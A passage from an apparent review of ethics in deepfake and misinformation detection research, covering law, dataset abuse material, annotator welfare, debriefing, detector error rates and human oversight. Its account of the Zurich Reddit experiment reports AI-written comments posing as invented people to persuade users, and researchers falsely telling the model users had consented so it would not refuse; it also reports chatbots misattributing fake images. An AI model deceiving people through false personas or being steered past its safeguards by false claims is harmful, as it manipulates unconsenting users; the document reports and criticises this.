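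In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that some images might be unsafe and that a caption could stand alone as disinformation about current events, but they describe no check for either problem. The danger was real, because the 112 graduate students who judged the material recognised only 60.3% of the generated images and 53.5% of the generated captions. Checking the images by hand would have been feasible, since the dataset has about 15,000 image-caption pairs and the SynthForensics reviewers inspected more than 20,000 videos.

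Aristombayeva and colleagues label each rewritten article as synthetic and forbid anyone to present the articles as factual reporting. This matters for defamation as well as honesty. In the United States, a politician who sues over a false statement must usually prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A research team that writes fakes knows they are false, so its best defence is that it never presented them as true. This is harder to show if the label is only in a separate file.

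A visible mark on an image is harder to lose, but a detector might learn to recognise the mark instead of the fake. Leotta and colleagues left out commercial video generators partly for this reason. A team can avoid this problem by keeping unmarked copies under restricted access and using marked ones in papers, talks and publicity.

Replacing real names with invented ones would protect people better than a label. This would work for detectors that judge writing style, but not for those that check claims against known facts about the person. A dataset could use invented names in its training data and real names in a smaller, restricted test set.

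### What the law requires

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, it makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person, including a "digital forgery", online without consent. For images of minors, the offence applies regardless of consent, but the publisher must intend to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. Since May 2026, platforms covered by the Act have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

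The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (GovInfo, 2025) has an exception that researchers might use. The offence does not cover a disclosure made "reasonably and in good faith" for a "legitimate medical, scientific, or education purpose". Sending a few examples to a laboratory that tests detectors might qualify. Releasing a collection for anyone to download would be much harder to defend as reasonable, because people could use it for other purposes. The exception applies only to the criminal offences, so a website that hosts a dataset could still have to remove an image after a complaint.

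Victims may find it difficult to sue. The Act does not expressly let them, and courts have not settled whether a 2022 federal law that allows lawsuits over real intimate images also covers forgeries. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an analysis from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, sets out both readings. Congress created separate offences for real and forged images and did not amend the 2022 law, which suggests that the law covers only real ones. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", which suggests that the 2022 law covers forgeries too.

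The EU's AI Act mainly protects the audience. Since August 2026, people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes have had to disclose that the content is artificial, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for research. The duty does not require consent from the person shown, so the team could meet it with a clear label and still show the shopkeeper throwing a brick.

European data protection law gives people more control over the use of photographs of them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a photograph of an identifiable living person is personal data, even if it is already public. A research team needs a legal basis for using it, such as consent, a university's public task or a legitimate interest. Stricter conditions apply if the team uses faces to identify people, for instance by converting each face into a code that can be used to find the same person elsewhere.

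The regulation makes allowances for research that has suitable safeguards. A team that gets pictures from a source other than the people in them need not inform each person if doing so would take disproportionate effort. It may also refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the research. A project with 33,000 scraped images could plausibly use the first allowance, but it would struggle to justify refusing one person's request to remove one picture.

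In 2025 Denmark's government proposed a more direct right over one's likeness. Its draft change to copyright law would let people object when someone publicly shares a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. The right would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions that include satire and parody. A public dataset of fakes might infringe it even if every item were labelled, but a fake that stayed in the laboratory would not. The change was due to take effect on 31 March 2026, and a team using Danish faces should check whether parliament has adopted it and in what form.

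### Abuse material in research datasets

US federal law prohibits possessing or distributing child sexual abuse material, with no general exception for research. A team therefore cannot weigh the value of this material against its possible harm, as it can with most disturbing fakes. The ban covers pictures altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual act and AI-made images indistinguishable from real abuse.

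Researchers have nevertheless acquired such material by accident. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected cases in LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion images used to train image generators. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the nonprofit behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* also names ImageNet and LAION-400M among general image collections where researchers have found pornography, intimate images shared without consent or known abuse material.

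Datasets built for safety research can have the same problem. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported known or suspected abuse images in NudeNet, a collection of nude pictures that researchers used to develop nudity detectors. Ciston warns that just downloading some datasets can create legal liability. A team that collects images from links should therefore check them against lists of known abuse material, through an organisation authorised to hold such lists, before storing or sharing any. If it finds a match, it should contact its lawyers and the national reporting hotline, and should not send the image to colleagues for a second opinion.

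These checks recognise only known images. Removing abuse images from training data does not make a generator safe either. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites evidence that models can still produce them after such filtering. Testing for this ability is legally risky, since a successful test may create an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed allowing authorised organisations to run such tests lawfully.

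### What detectors miss when abuse is missing

Excluding sexual and violent fakes from a dataset protects the people shown, but it leaves detectors less prepared for some of the most harmful material. The size of this effect is uncertain, because a detector may depend more on how a fake was made than on what it shows. Leotta and colleagues trained nine detectors from scratch on their fully generated videos. Eight of the nine had average AUCs between 0.50 and 0.65, close to guessing, on older datasets of manipulated faces. The generated videos recreated scenes from two of the three older datasets, so the difference in how the fakes were made probably explains much of the failure.

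This suggests that harmless fakes made with the right kind of tool could provide much of the training a detector needs. A program that replaces clothing with a naked body may leave similar traces when it replaces a coat with a shirt. But the result may not hold for nude images, because skin has a different texture from cloth and the edit may cover more of the picture. Partly altered photographs are a known weakness of the commercial detector that Cui and colleagues used.

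Adults could give separate, specific consent to appear in sexual test material. The team would need permission from both the person whose face appears and the person whose body does. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* notes that deepfake researchers have used nude images without such permission. Participants would also need stronger protection than BabelFake offers, because a leak would harm them far more. The safest arrangement might be to keep the images on one secure computer and never distribute them.

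A team can also send its detector to an organisation that lawfully holds abusive images, such as a platform, victim-support service or police unit. The organisation could run the detector and return only the error rates, so the researchers would not see the images and no new copies would circulate. This would work best for testing, though an organisation with enough computing power could also retrain the detector and check that it revealed nothing about individual images before returning it.

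Adult victims can use StopNCII.org to turn an intimate image into a digital fingerprint on their own device and share only the fingerprint, which participating platforms use to find copies. This can stop a known fake from spreading even if every detector misses it, but developers can't use the fingerprint to train a detector to recognise new fakes.

A team that has tested its detector only on clothed adults should state this plainly in its paper. Otherwise, a moderator might accept a "genuine" verdict on a sexual image and leave it online, although the detector was never tested on sexual fakes.

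## How are annotators, participants and readers protected?

Someone has to look at the worst fakes to keep them out of a dataset. Five people screened the SynthForensics videos, looking for nudity and violence among more than 20,000 clips. Other people see fakes when they label them, take part in experiments on who believes them, or read the finished paper.

Kirk and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, distinguish three groups that harmful text can hurt: the people it describes, those who collect, label or study it, and those who read or review the research. They accept that researchers will work with such text, because it is already in many datasets and nobody can tackle the harm without studying it. They offer guidelines and a checklist, HarmCheck, for reporting how a team handled it. Participants in experiments also need protection, because they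 may not know that what they are reading is false.

### What annotators have to look at

Some news photographs show wars, accidents and crime scenes, so the imagined team's annotators could spend hours looking at injured people. Researchers usually protect annotators by describing the material before they agree to the work, letting them skip items or leave, limiting their hours, paying them fairly and offering support.

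Before annotation of XPlainVerse began, Narang and colleagues screened the images for sexual or distressing content and worked through examples with their twelve annotators. The annotators could withdraw at any time. Their pay did not depend on the labels they gave, so they had no financial reason to choose the labels the researchers hoped for.

Screening is the most direct of these protections because it prevents exposure, but Narang and colleagues acknowledge that it is imperfect. If 1% of 10,000 images are disturbing and a filter catches 95% of those, five will still reach the annotators. Annotators therefore need a way to skip images even after screening.

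Screening by hand also shifts the exposure to the people doing the screening. For So-Fake, a benchmark of social media images, five reviewers removed harmful and sensitive pictures. In their ethics statement, Huang, Li and colleagues report that annotators and evaluators gave consent, but they mention no limits on exposure and no support for anyone who viewed the rejected pictures.

Blurring is less useful for annotators looking for signs of manipulation than for content moderators, who can often recognise nudity in a blurred picture, because the annotators have to examine the details. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, catalogued visible faults in AI-made faces and found skin patterns that people could recognise only under magnification. When annotators need to look this closely, a team could show them only the altered part of a disturbing picture, or choose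 a milder picture with the same kind of edit.

A less obvious risk with text is that a false claim can start to seem true after many readings. Kanaan and colleagues told their annotators that the content might be misleading, and asked them to judge its credibility without endorsing or spreading it. They paid annotators outside the team $15 an hour. A team could also tell its annotators afterwards which claims were false, as it would with participants in an experiment.

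The right to withdraw gives less protection to people who depend on the researchers. Narang and colleagues recruited through academic networks, and their annotators were affiliated with university research groups. A student in that position might worry that leaving would annoy a future supervisor or referee. Letting annotators withdraw through someone outside the project would reduce this pressure.

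These projects offer little evidence that the precautions work. The ethics statements by Narang and Kanaan and their colleagues describe what the teams did but not how the annotators felt afterwards. Guo and colleagues measured stress, but among participants who were learning to spot fake faces. On a five-point scale, average stress rose from 2.36 to 2.38 after general training, an increase that was statistically significant but too small to matter much. After training on one particular generator, it went from 2.09 to 2.00.

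Five months later, the participants who returned reported no significant increase in stress. But 182 of the 524 did not complete the follow-up, and people who had disliked the experience may have been less likely to return. The team had also removed disturbing pictures beforehand. The results suggest that looking at ordinary fake faces is not very stressful, but they can't show whether warnings or breaks protect someone who labels pictures of violence.

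Even mild material may affect some people. Deepfake detection training "increases emotional distress and reduces self-efficacy" (people's confidence in their own ability), according to the title of an earlier study by Diel and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues cite. Asking annotators about stress after each session would take a minute. A team with only twelve annotators could not measure small effects this way, but it might notice that one of them was struggling.

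### Does debriefing undo the deception?

Guo and colleagues explained their study's purpose to participants before asking for consent. This was easy because the task was to tell real faces from fake ones. Explaining the purpose is harder for the imagined team, which wants to know how many people would believe its altered photographs during ordinary reading. Participants who are warned about the fakes will probably look more carefully than they otherwise would.

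Researchers often hide part of a study's purpose from participants and explain it afterwards in what psychologists call a debriefing. The team can still get partial consent by telling participants that some information will be inaccurate or withheld until the end, without saying which items are false. In the United States, participants' agreement to this could also spare the team a full ethics review.

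Hiding a study's purpose is much easier to defend if the debriefing removes the false beliefs. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) tested this with 1,547 people who had read fake news stories about COVID-19 in an earlier experiment and then received a detailed debriefing. One week later, their false beliefs and false memories about the stories had declined. The stories had also slightly changed what people planned to do about their health in the original experiment, but this effect had disappeared.

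Ordinary forgetting might explain part of the decline, but participants were also less likely to believe or "remember" fake stories they had not seen before, which forgetting would not easily explain. The debriefing seems to have made them more cautious about misinformation in general. That is welcome unless they also become suspicious of true stories, so a team checking whether its own debriefing worked should include some true ones.

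Murphy also worked on a harder test of debriefing, *Unringing the bell*, which followed up an experiment on false childhood memories. Each participant had signed up with a relative, usually their mother, who supplied real details from the participant's childhood. The researchers used these details to invent a story in which the participant, aged five, got lost while shopping, and held two video interviews about it. At the end of the second interview, they explained that the event was fictional and how they had made it up. The follow-up found that this debriefing worked, even though the false story was personal and appeared to come from a trusted relative.

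Doctored video may have more lasting effects. In a 2012 study, *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, researchers used altered clips to make 20 people believe they had performed actions that they had not. After the debriefing, participants believed in the fake actions no more than in new actions they had not performed, but some were left with "non-believed memories", which still feel real to people who no longer think the event happened.

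With only 20 participants, that study could have missed a small remaining effect on belief. But its result suggests a risk in deepfake research. A participant may accept that a video of a politician was fake and still picture the scene when the politician's name comes up.

Greene and Murphy's conclusion applies to a careful and thorough debriefing. A line saying that "some stories were false" might not work as well, because participants could guess wrongly about which ones. The imagined team should show each altered photograph again beside the original, say what it changed, and ask a question or two to check that the participant has understood. People who close the browser halfway through will have seen the fakes but not the explanation, so the team should plan for them too, for example by showing the debriefing as they leave or sending it afterwards.

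### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers can debrief the people they deceived only if they can reach them. University of Zurich researchers had no reliable way to do this in their experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes how the researchers posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 to see whether the replies would change people's minds.

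The accounts made more than a thousand comments, some under invented identities. These included a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* also lists a male survivor of sexual assault. The forum's moderators said the researchers had used AI to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and tailored replies to those traits. The moderators also said the ethics committee had not reviewed this change to the plan.

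iAfrica reports that the researchers also falsely told the AI, in its instructions, that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". If they did this to stop the model from refusing, they bypassed a safeguard in the kind of situation it was meant for.

Ho (2025) reports that the Reddit experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. The ethics committee of the university's arts and social sciences faculty reviewed the project in 2024. The university later said that the committee had considered this study exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

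The experiment did not follow the committee's advice. The forum banned automated accounts and undisclosed AI comments, and its users did not know about the study. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the university as saying that the committee's assessments are "recommendations that are not legally binding" and that researchers are responsible for their own projects.

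The researchers told the moderators by email only after the experiment ended. The moderators informed the forum on 26 April 2025 and also complained to the university. They called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it was sending the researchers formal legal demands, but did not immediately say what it was demanding.

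At first the university stood by its approval, although the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Within days, the university said it would investigate the case and examine how its committee assessed such studies. The committee said it intended to review projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities before researchers experimented on them. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

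In their email, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but their main defence was that it was crucial to study the subject "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They also said that the benefits outweighed the risks and that a human had checked every comment for harmful or unethical content before posting it. Their main defence has some merit, because real propagandists will not identify themselves, and people who know they are in an experiment may respond differently.

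The human check is a weaker defence. The checkers could catch an insult or dangerous advice, but they let the invented identities through because these were part of the design. A survivor of sexual assault who replied to the invented survivor might have shared painful memories with a program. The checkers also belonged to the team that wanted the experiment to succeed.

Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, writing for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, conclude that "this experiment was unethical" and that the researchers had failed the people they may have manipulated. They object to experiments done secretly and without regard for the people involved but, as the title suggests, not to experiments on online platforms in general.

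The team could have asked the moderators for permission, or recruited volunteers who agreed to debate on a private copy of the forum where AI ran some of the accounts. It could also have generated replies to old posts and paid people to say which they found persuasive. These designs are less realistic, since volunteers may care less about the opinions they defend. But the researchers would have known whom to debrief, and could probably have published their findings.

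Without publication, outsiders can't properly assess the results. A draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often users marked their view as changed. Some of that advantage may have come from the false identities rather than better arguments, since readers might trust a trauma counsellor's account of trauma whatever its quality. The draft also reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but some may have suspected it without saying so.

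The people who read the comments without replying are the hardest to protect. They may have changed their minds because of a made-up experience, and the researchers have no list of them. An ethics committee reviewing a similar study should therefore require the moderators' written permission before the study starts, and it needs the power to enforce that requirement.

### How papers print fakes

Readers of a research paper know that they are reading about misinformation, so they need less protection than Reddit users did. Many papers rely on a warning. *COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 15,992 true and false claims drawn from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers add to posts on X. Its first page carries a warning that it contains examples of misleading content "used solely for illustration purposes".

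Such a warning is honest and short, but it does not help a reader recognise a particular false claim several pages later. A paper can help more by marking each false example where it appears and printing the correct information beside it. Someone who skims the paper sees only what is next to the example, without the detailed debriefing that a participant in an experiment may get.

Authors can blur distressing pictures in the paper and let readers choose whether to open a clear version. A warning should come before the picture and say what it shows, since "harmful content" could mean either swearing or a photograph of a corpse. Blurring a genuine photograph with a false caption is pointless, because only the caption misleads.

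Peer reviewers can't skip a paper's examples as easily as other readers, because they need to read them to judge the paper properly. Kirk and colleagues include reviewers among the people harmful text can affect. Authors could describe disturbing material when they submit, so that the conference can find reviewers willing to see it.

Labels also protect people who never read the paper. A search engine or social media post may show a copied figure without its caption. An appendix to the So-Fake paper, for example, contains an altered screenshot of a post by Mark Zuckerberg about Lionel Messi and the World Cup. The caption identifies it as tampered, but someone can easily crop it out.

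The alteration would be hard to spot without it. One component of the team's own detection system judged the screenshot real and found "no obvious visual seams". This example would probably do little damage, because the post is about football and message traffic. A fake announcement by an election official could do much more damage if it circulated in the same way.

A label inside the picture survives copying, but someone can crop it out if it is in a corner, and it may hide what the authors want to show if it covers the middle. A faint word repeated across the whole picture is a reasonable compromise, particularly if the authors also print an enlarged view of the altered area, which is little use as propaganda by itself.

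False text is harder to label permanently, because anyone can copy a paragraph without its label. Authors can print short extracts instead of complete fake articles, and use invented names where the example doesn't depend on a real person. They should take the same care with slides, press releases and social media posts about the paper, which often reach more people than the paper does.

### Who needs ethics approval?

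Ethics boards could check many of these protections before a project starts, but similar human work receives very different treatment. The study of fake faces by Guo and colleagues involved researchers in China, Britain and Germany, and used different arrangements for its participants and annotators. The table compares it with three other projects.

| Project | People involved | Formal review | Basis |
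|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, experiment | 608 people recruited online | Approved | An ethics group at Cambridge's business school reviewed it |
| Guo and colleagues, labelling | Five volunteers | None | Xinjiang University did not require review of such low-risk work |
| Huang, Li and colleagues (So-Fake) | Annotators and evaluators | None | The team considered the tasks low-risk and reported answers only in aggregate |
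| Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (CommunityFact) | Paid online annotators and an in-house check | Exempt | The data were public and the risk to participants was minimal |
| Narang and colleagues (XPlainVerse) | Twelve annotators and ten evaluators | Approved | One approval covered the institutions involved |

Singh and Mujtahid's study received an exemption after a departmental committee at their university considered their plans and agreed that the risk was low. Huang, Li and colleagues give similar reasons for having no review, but their paper mentions no outside body that agreed with them. Researchers may be right about the risk and still be poor judges of it, because review delays work they want to start.

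The five volunteers in the study by Guo and colleagues probably faced little danger. Each labelled 100 AI-made faces, and the team collected no personal or sensitive data from them. Pay is a more serious question, because the volunteers received nothing even though the team built its training materials on their labels. Participants in the main experiment received an average of roughly £7 for about half an hour, made up of a £5 payment and bonuses of £5 or £10 for the top 30%.

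Unpaid work can be fair if people are really free to refuse. Guo and colleagues state that all five took part voluntarily and were not co-authors, and thank them in the paper. A reviewer might still have asked how the team recruited them and whether any depended on the researchers for grades or a job. The Cambridge approval covered only the experiments with participants recruited online, so nobody there had a reason to ask about the five.

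Differences between universities' ethics requirements matter more when the material is more disturbing. A team that labels violent photographs in one country and tests readers in another could get ethics approval that covers only the readers, even though the annotators might spend weeks looking at unscreened pictures and the readers only half an hour looking at screened ones. Such a team should describe all its human work, including the screening it does itself, to every ethics board involved, and apply the strictest board's conditions to everyone.

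## What human oversight does a released detector need?

A released detector can affect people who never took part in the research, including photographers and writers whose genuine work it flags as fake. How much protection they need depends partly on how often its flags are wrong, which published accuracy figures can badly understate.

Suppose a news agency runs the imagined team's detector on 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are fake. The detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine photographs. It therefore flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine photographs, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or 15%, are right. On a test set that was half fake, the same detector would have an accuracy of 92.5%, and 95% of its alarms would be right.

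The share of flagged items that are fake is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of all items that are fake, t is the share of fakes the detector catches and f is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. In the table, t is 90%, f is 5% and only p varies.

| Share of fakes | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
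| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

A good benchmark score therefore does not justify removing a photograph automatically or accusing someone of forgery. The agency would also need to know how common fakes are among its own photographs. It could estimate this by checking a random sample by hand, including photographs that the detector passed. If about 1% were fake, a sample of 100 would contain one on average, so the agency would have to check many hundreds.

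Published detectors have the same problem. *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) reports 95.9% accuracy on 20,000 faces, half of them synthetic, but does not give separate error rates for real and synthetic faces. If the two rates were equal and only 1% of faces were synthetic, about 19% of the faces the detector flagged would be synthetic.

FakeSpotter, the detector of manipulative writing, wrongly flagged 21% of genuine short texts and 23% of genuine long ones. In its test set, where just over half the texts were misinformation, 41 of the 50 short texts it flagged were misinformation. If only 1% of texts were misinformation and the error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 4%. Even in its top category, "very likely misinformation", only about 6% of texts would be misinformation, compared with 42 of 48 in the test.

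### The cost of a wrong flag

Wrong flags have already embarrassed politicians who shared images and led to accusations against writers. They may also make readers trust legitimate sources less. Spitale and Germani cite research on this "tainted truth effect", which occurs when accurate information is labelled as false. They also cite evidence that prominent fact-checking warnings can reduce belief in false claims while making people more sceptical of true ones.

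Some people dismiss genuine material as fake without using a detector. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a montage of his gaffes was AI-generated, and in 2024 made the same claim about a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters. Mark Robinson, then North Carolina's lieutenant governor, blamed AI after CNN reported that he had made offensive comments on a pornography forum.

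A public detector could make false claims that genuine photographs are fake more convincing. Suppose a politician wants to discredit 20 genuine photographs of a rival's rally, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine photographs. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The politician could publish that result and ignore the others. Journalists who report a detector's verdict should ask how many photographs the person who supplied it tested.

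A correct verdict can mislead too. PolitiFact found that many viral items in 2024 were "cheap fakes", authentic material that someone had deceptively edited without AI. A detector that looks for traces of AI could correctly find none in such an item, or in a genuine photograph with a false caption. A person still has to decide whether the item is misleading.

### What developers ask of users

Developers often address these dangers by asking users to keep people involved. Spitale and Germani discourage turning FakeSpotter's scores into "binary, consequential decisions without human oversight". Singh and colleagues present CommunityFact, their benchmark of true and false claims from X, as a resource for systems that assist rather than replace human moderators. Korchi and Waga want detector results to support independent verification and human judgement when the consequences are serious.

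All three requests are sensible, but none specifies who should review or what power the reviewer should have. Spitale and Germani do not even make human review a condition of access to the parts of FakeSpotter they withheld.

FakeSpotter's design helps a reviewer more than its warning does. The tool scores each text three times and reports a caution index, which rises when the scores vary, when the text seems ironic, or when its two estimates of risk differ. In the test, the detector made significantly more mistakes on texts in its two "uncertain" categories than on the others, so a fact-checking team with little time could start with those texts.

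Human review should also cover texts that the detector does not flag. In the test, 9 of the 28 texts that FakeSpotter rated "likely true" were misinformation. The tool is also likely to wrongly flag true texts that are angry or one-sided, because it measures how a text persuades, not whether its claims are correct. It cannot reliably tell satire from misinformation either. Reviewers should check the claims in a flagged text, because confirming only that the text is emotional would repeat the tool's mistake.

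### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence that the detector did not have. For a photograph, this could be the original camera file, the earliest copy online, other pictures of the same event or a call to someone who was there. The CommunityFact results suggest how much outside evidence can matter, although they concern AI models, not people. With web search, Grok-4.3's F1 score rose from 54% to 84% and GPT-5-nano's from 38% to 76%.

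Citing more links does not always make a detector more useful. Singh and colleagues found that Grok cited an average of 21.9 web addresses per claim, far more than a moderator could read in a few minutes. When they gave it the links that Community Notes volunteers had used, it cited 13.9 and its score rose by about two points. A detector's usefulness to moderators may also depend on the claim's language and subject. On claims about finance, GPT-5-nano with web search scored 84% in Japanese but 59% in French.

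A reviewer should be able to record that a claim is disputed or that the evidence is insufficient, because some disputes have no simple verdict. In an audit of CommunityFact, independent judgements differed from 9.7% of the labels. Some of these differences concerned contested questions, such as the status of Kashmir, where both sides could reasonably defend their answer.

If each of the 585 flagged photographs takes ten minutes to review, the agency needs 97.5 hours to find 90 fakes, or about 65 minutes per fake. If only 0.1% of the photographs are fake, each fake takes more than nine hours to find. A platform that handles a million photographs a day, 1% of them fake, would need about 1,200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

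Raising the detector's threshold would reduce this work. If the stricter setting caught 70% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs, the agency would have 169 photographs to review, 70 of them fake, and could finish in about 28 hours. But it would miss 30 fakes instead of 10. A newsroom deciding which pictures to print might prefer the lower threshold, since it can hold a picture until someone has checked it.

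Platforms have a reasonable case for automating some steps, because a fake can reach millions of people while it waits for review. Automation is easiest to defend when the step is mild and reversible, such as asking whoever posted the picture for its source or briefly leaving it out of recommendations. Even a short delay can cost a photographer the sale of a breaking-news picture, so platforms should set a deadline for human review.

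The reviewer must also be free to disagree with the detector. A platform can test this by secretly adding known genuine photographs to the review queue. If reviewers reject nearly all of them, they are probably approving the detector's verdicts without checking. This is likely when managers reward speed or require written explanations only from reviewers who overrule the detector.

People whose work the detector wrongly flags need to be able to appeal to someone other than the first reviewer. They should see the reason for the decision and be allowed to submit the original file or neighbouring frames. Someone who took a photograph years ago may no longer have either, so missing proof should not count as evidence of forgery. Victims of a fake also need a way to challenge a verdict that it is genuine.

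The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small online platforms to let users contest removals, and bars them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. This protects people who post on a platform, but it would not help a student whose teacher trusted a detector or a photographer whose agency did.

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for some police uses of detectors. The European Commission's 2021 draft listed police tools for detecting deepfakes as high-risk. The final Act dropped that entry but kept one for AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. A detector that helps decide whether a suspect's alibi video is genuine seems to fall under this entry, while one that only sorts tips from the public might not.

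Under the Act, the police must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people must be able to override the system and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These would be good minimum conditions for a platform or newsroom too, even where the law does not require them.

### Can people correct a detector's mistakes?

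Human review helps only if people can recognise the detector's mistakes. In an October 2026 experiment, Guo and colleagues asked 524 people to tell real faces from fakes made by one of five generators released between 2020 and 2025. Participants judged ten single images as real or fake and chose the real face in ten pairs, then repeated both tasks with new images after a short training session.

Some participants received general training, which consisted of a five-minute video and ten practice questions about faults found across all five generators. The others watched a one- to three-minute video about the generator they were being tested on, then answered five practice questions. The table shows their average accuracy on single images, where guessing would score about 50%.

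| Generator | Before general training | After general training | Before specific training | After specific training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

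The two newest generators were the easiest to recognise. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a polished, idealised look that people notice without training, whereas the StyleGAN models leave smaller faults in skin and accessories. But the real faces in the study came from Flickr, and a politician's official portrait may look polished too, so reviewers who relied on this cue could reject genuine professional photographs. The researchers also did not retouch their fakes to look less perfect, which someone making a fake could do.

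Specific training worked better than general training for single images from the three newest generators. Reviewers who know which generator to suspect could benefit from specific training, but the source of a suspicious picture is usually unknown. Choosing between two faces was easier than judging one, and Guo and colleagues recommend that websites show an authentic image for comparison. This would work well when a fake alters an existing photograph that the reviewer can find, but not when the whole scene is invented, because there is no original to compare it with.

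General training also made people worse at recognising real faces in tests that used StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. This is a particular problem for reviewers of flagged items, whose main task is to clear the genuine ones. Their training should include many genuine photographs that look suspicious, and managers should measure how often reviewers wrongly reject real pictures as well as how many fakes they catch.

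Suppose reviewers check the 585 flagged photographs only by looking at them, and are equally accurate on real and fake pictures. At 57% accuracy, about the human level for StyleGAN2 images before training, they would confirm 51 of the 90 fakes and wrongly confirm 213 genuine photographs as fake. Only 19% of the confirmed photographs would be fake, compared with 15% of those originally flagged. At 89% accuracy, about the human level for Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, they would confirm 80 fakes and 54 genuine photographs, so about 60% would be fake.

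These figures depend on people and detectors making unrelated mistakes. If unusually smooth skin in a real photograph misleads both, human review will correct fewer errors. Reviewers may do better if they can examine evidence beyond the picture, which participants in this experiment could not. The test also used large, clear images of single faces, while many pictures on social media are small, compressed or crowded.

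The participants had no detector to help them, so the experiment doesn't measure how a wrong score would affect a reviewer. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work by Boyd and colleagues in which AI support improved people's accuracy on deepfake images. That benefit depends on people knowing when to reject the advice. A team could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. It could also add unflagged pictures to the queue, so that reviewers can't assume the detector flagged everything in it.

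### Chatbots as a second opinion

A reviewer in a hurry might ask a chatbot whether an image is real. Most chatbots did badly at this in the Brennan Center tests that Ahmed describes. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that chatbots often called AI-generated images real, linked them to events and credited them to real photographers.

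A false photo credit is more dangerous than a wrong answer alone, because it looks like the outside evidence a reviewer should look for. The chatbots' written answers also need checking, because half of their responses to election conspiracy theories contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

A chatbot's answer about a fake image can be partly right and still mislead. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) describes an image of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's character. Google's Gemini had generated the whole image, but when asked about it, Gemini answered that Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men. Someone who already doubted that Grimace was there might take this answer as confirmation that the rest was genuine.

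Publishing a correction does not reliably stop AI models from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims before and after its fact-checkers had written about them. A newsroom could use a chatbot to suggest where to look, but a person should open the sources before using the answer.

People on X often ask Grok about a claim in a public thread, so other readers see its answer without a moderator checking it first. The platform could add a way to submit corrections and show them beside the original answer. Otherwise, readers who saw a wrong answer may never see the correction.

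### Public and restricted detectors

Journalists and ordinary users need some access to detectors. California's AI Transparency Act has required large developers to offer users a detection tool since 2 August 2026, according to Compliance Week. In the EU, 82 companies that signed part of a code of practice also agreed to build detectors.

Compliance was poor at first. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a survey of 13 companies by Indicator and WITNESS, a human-rights group. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the others had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. The other detectors could wrongly reassure even someone who had chosen the right company's tool.

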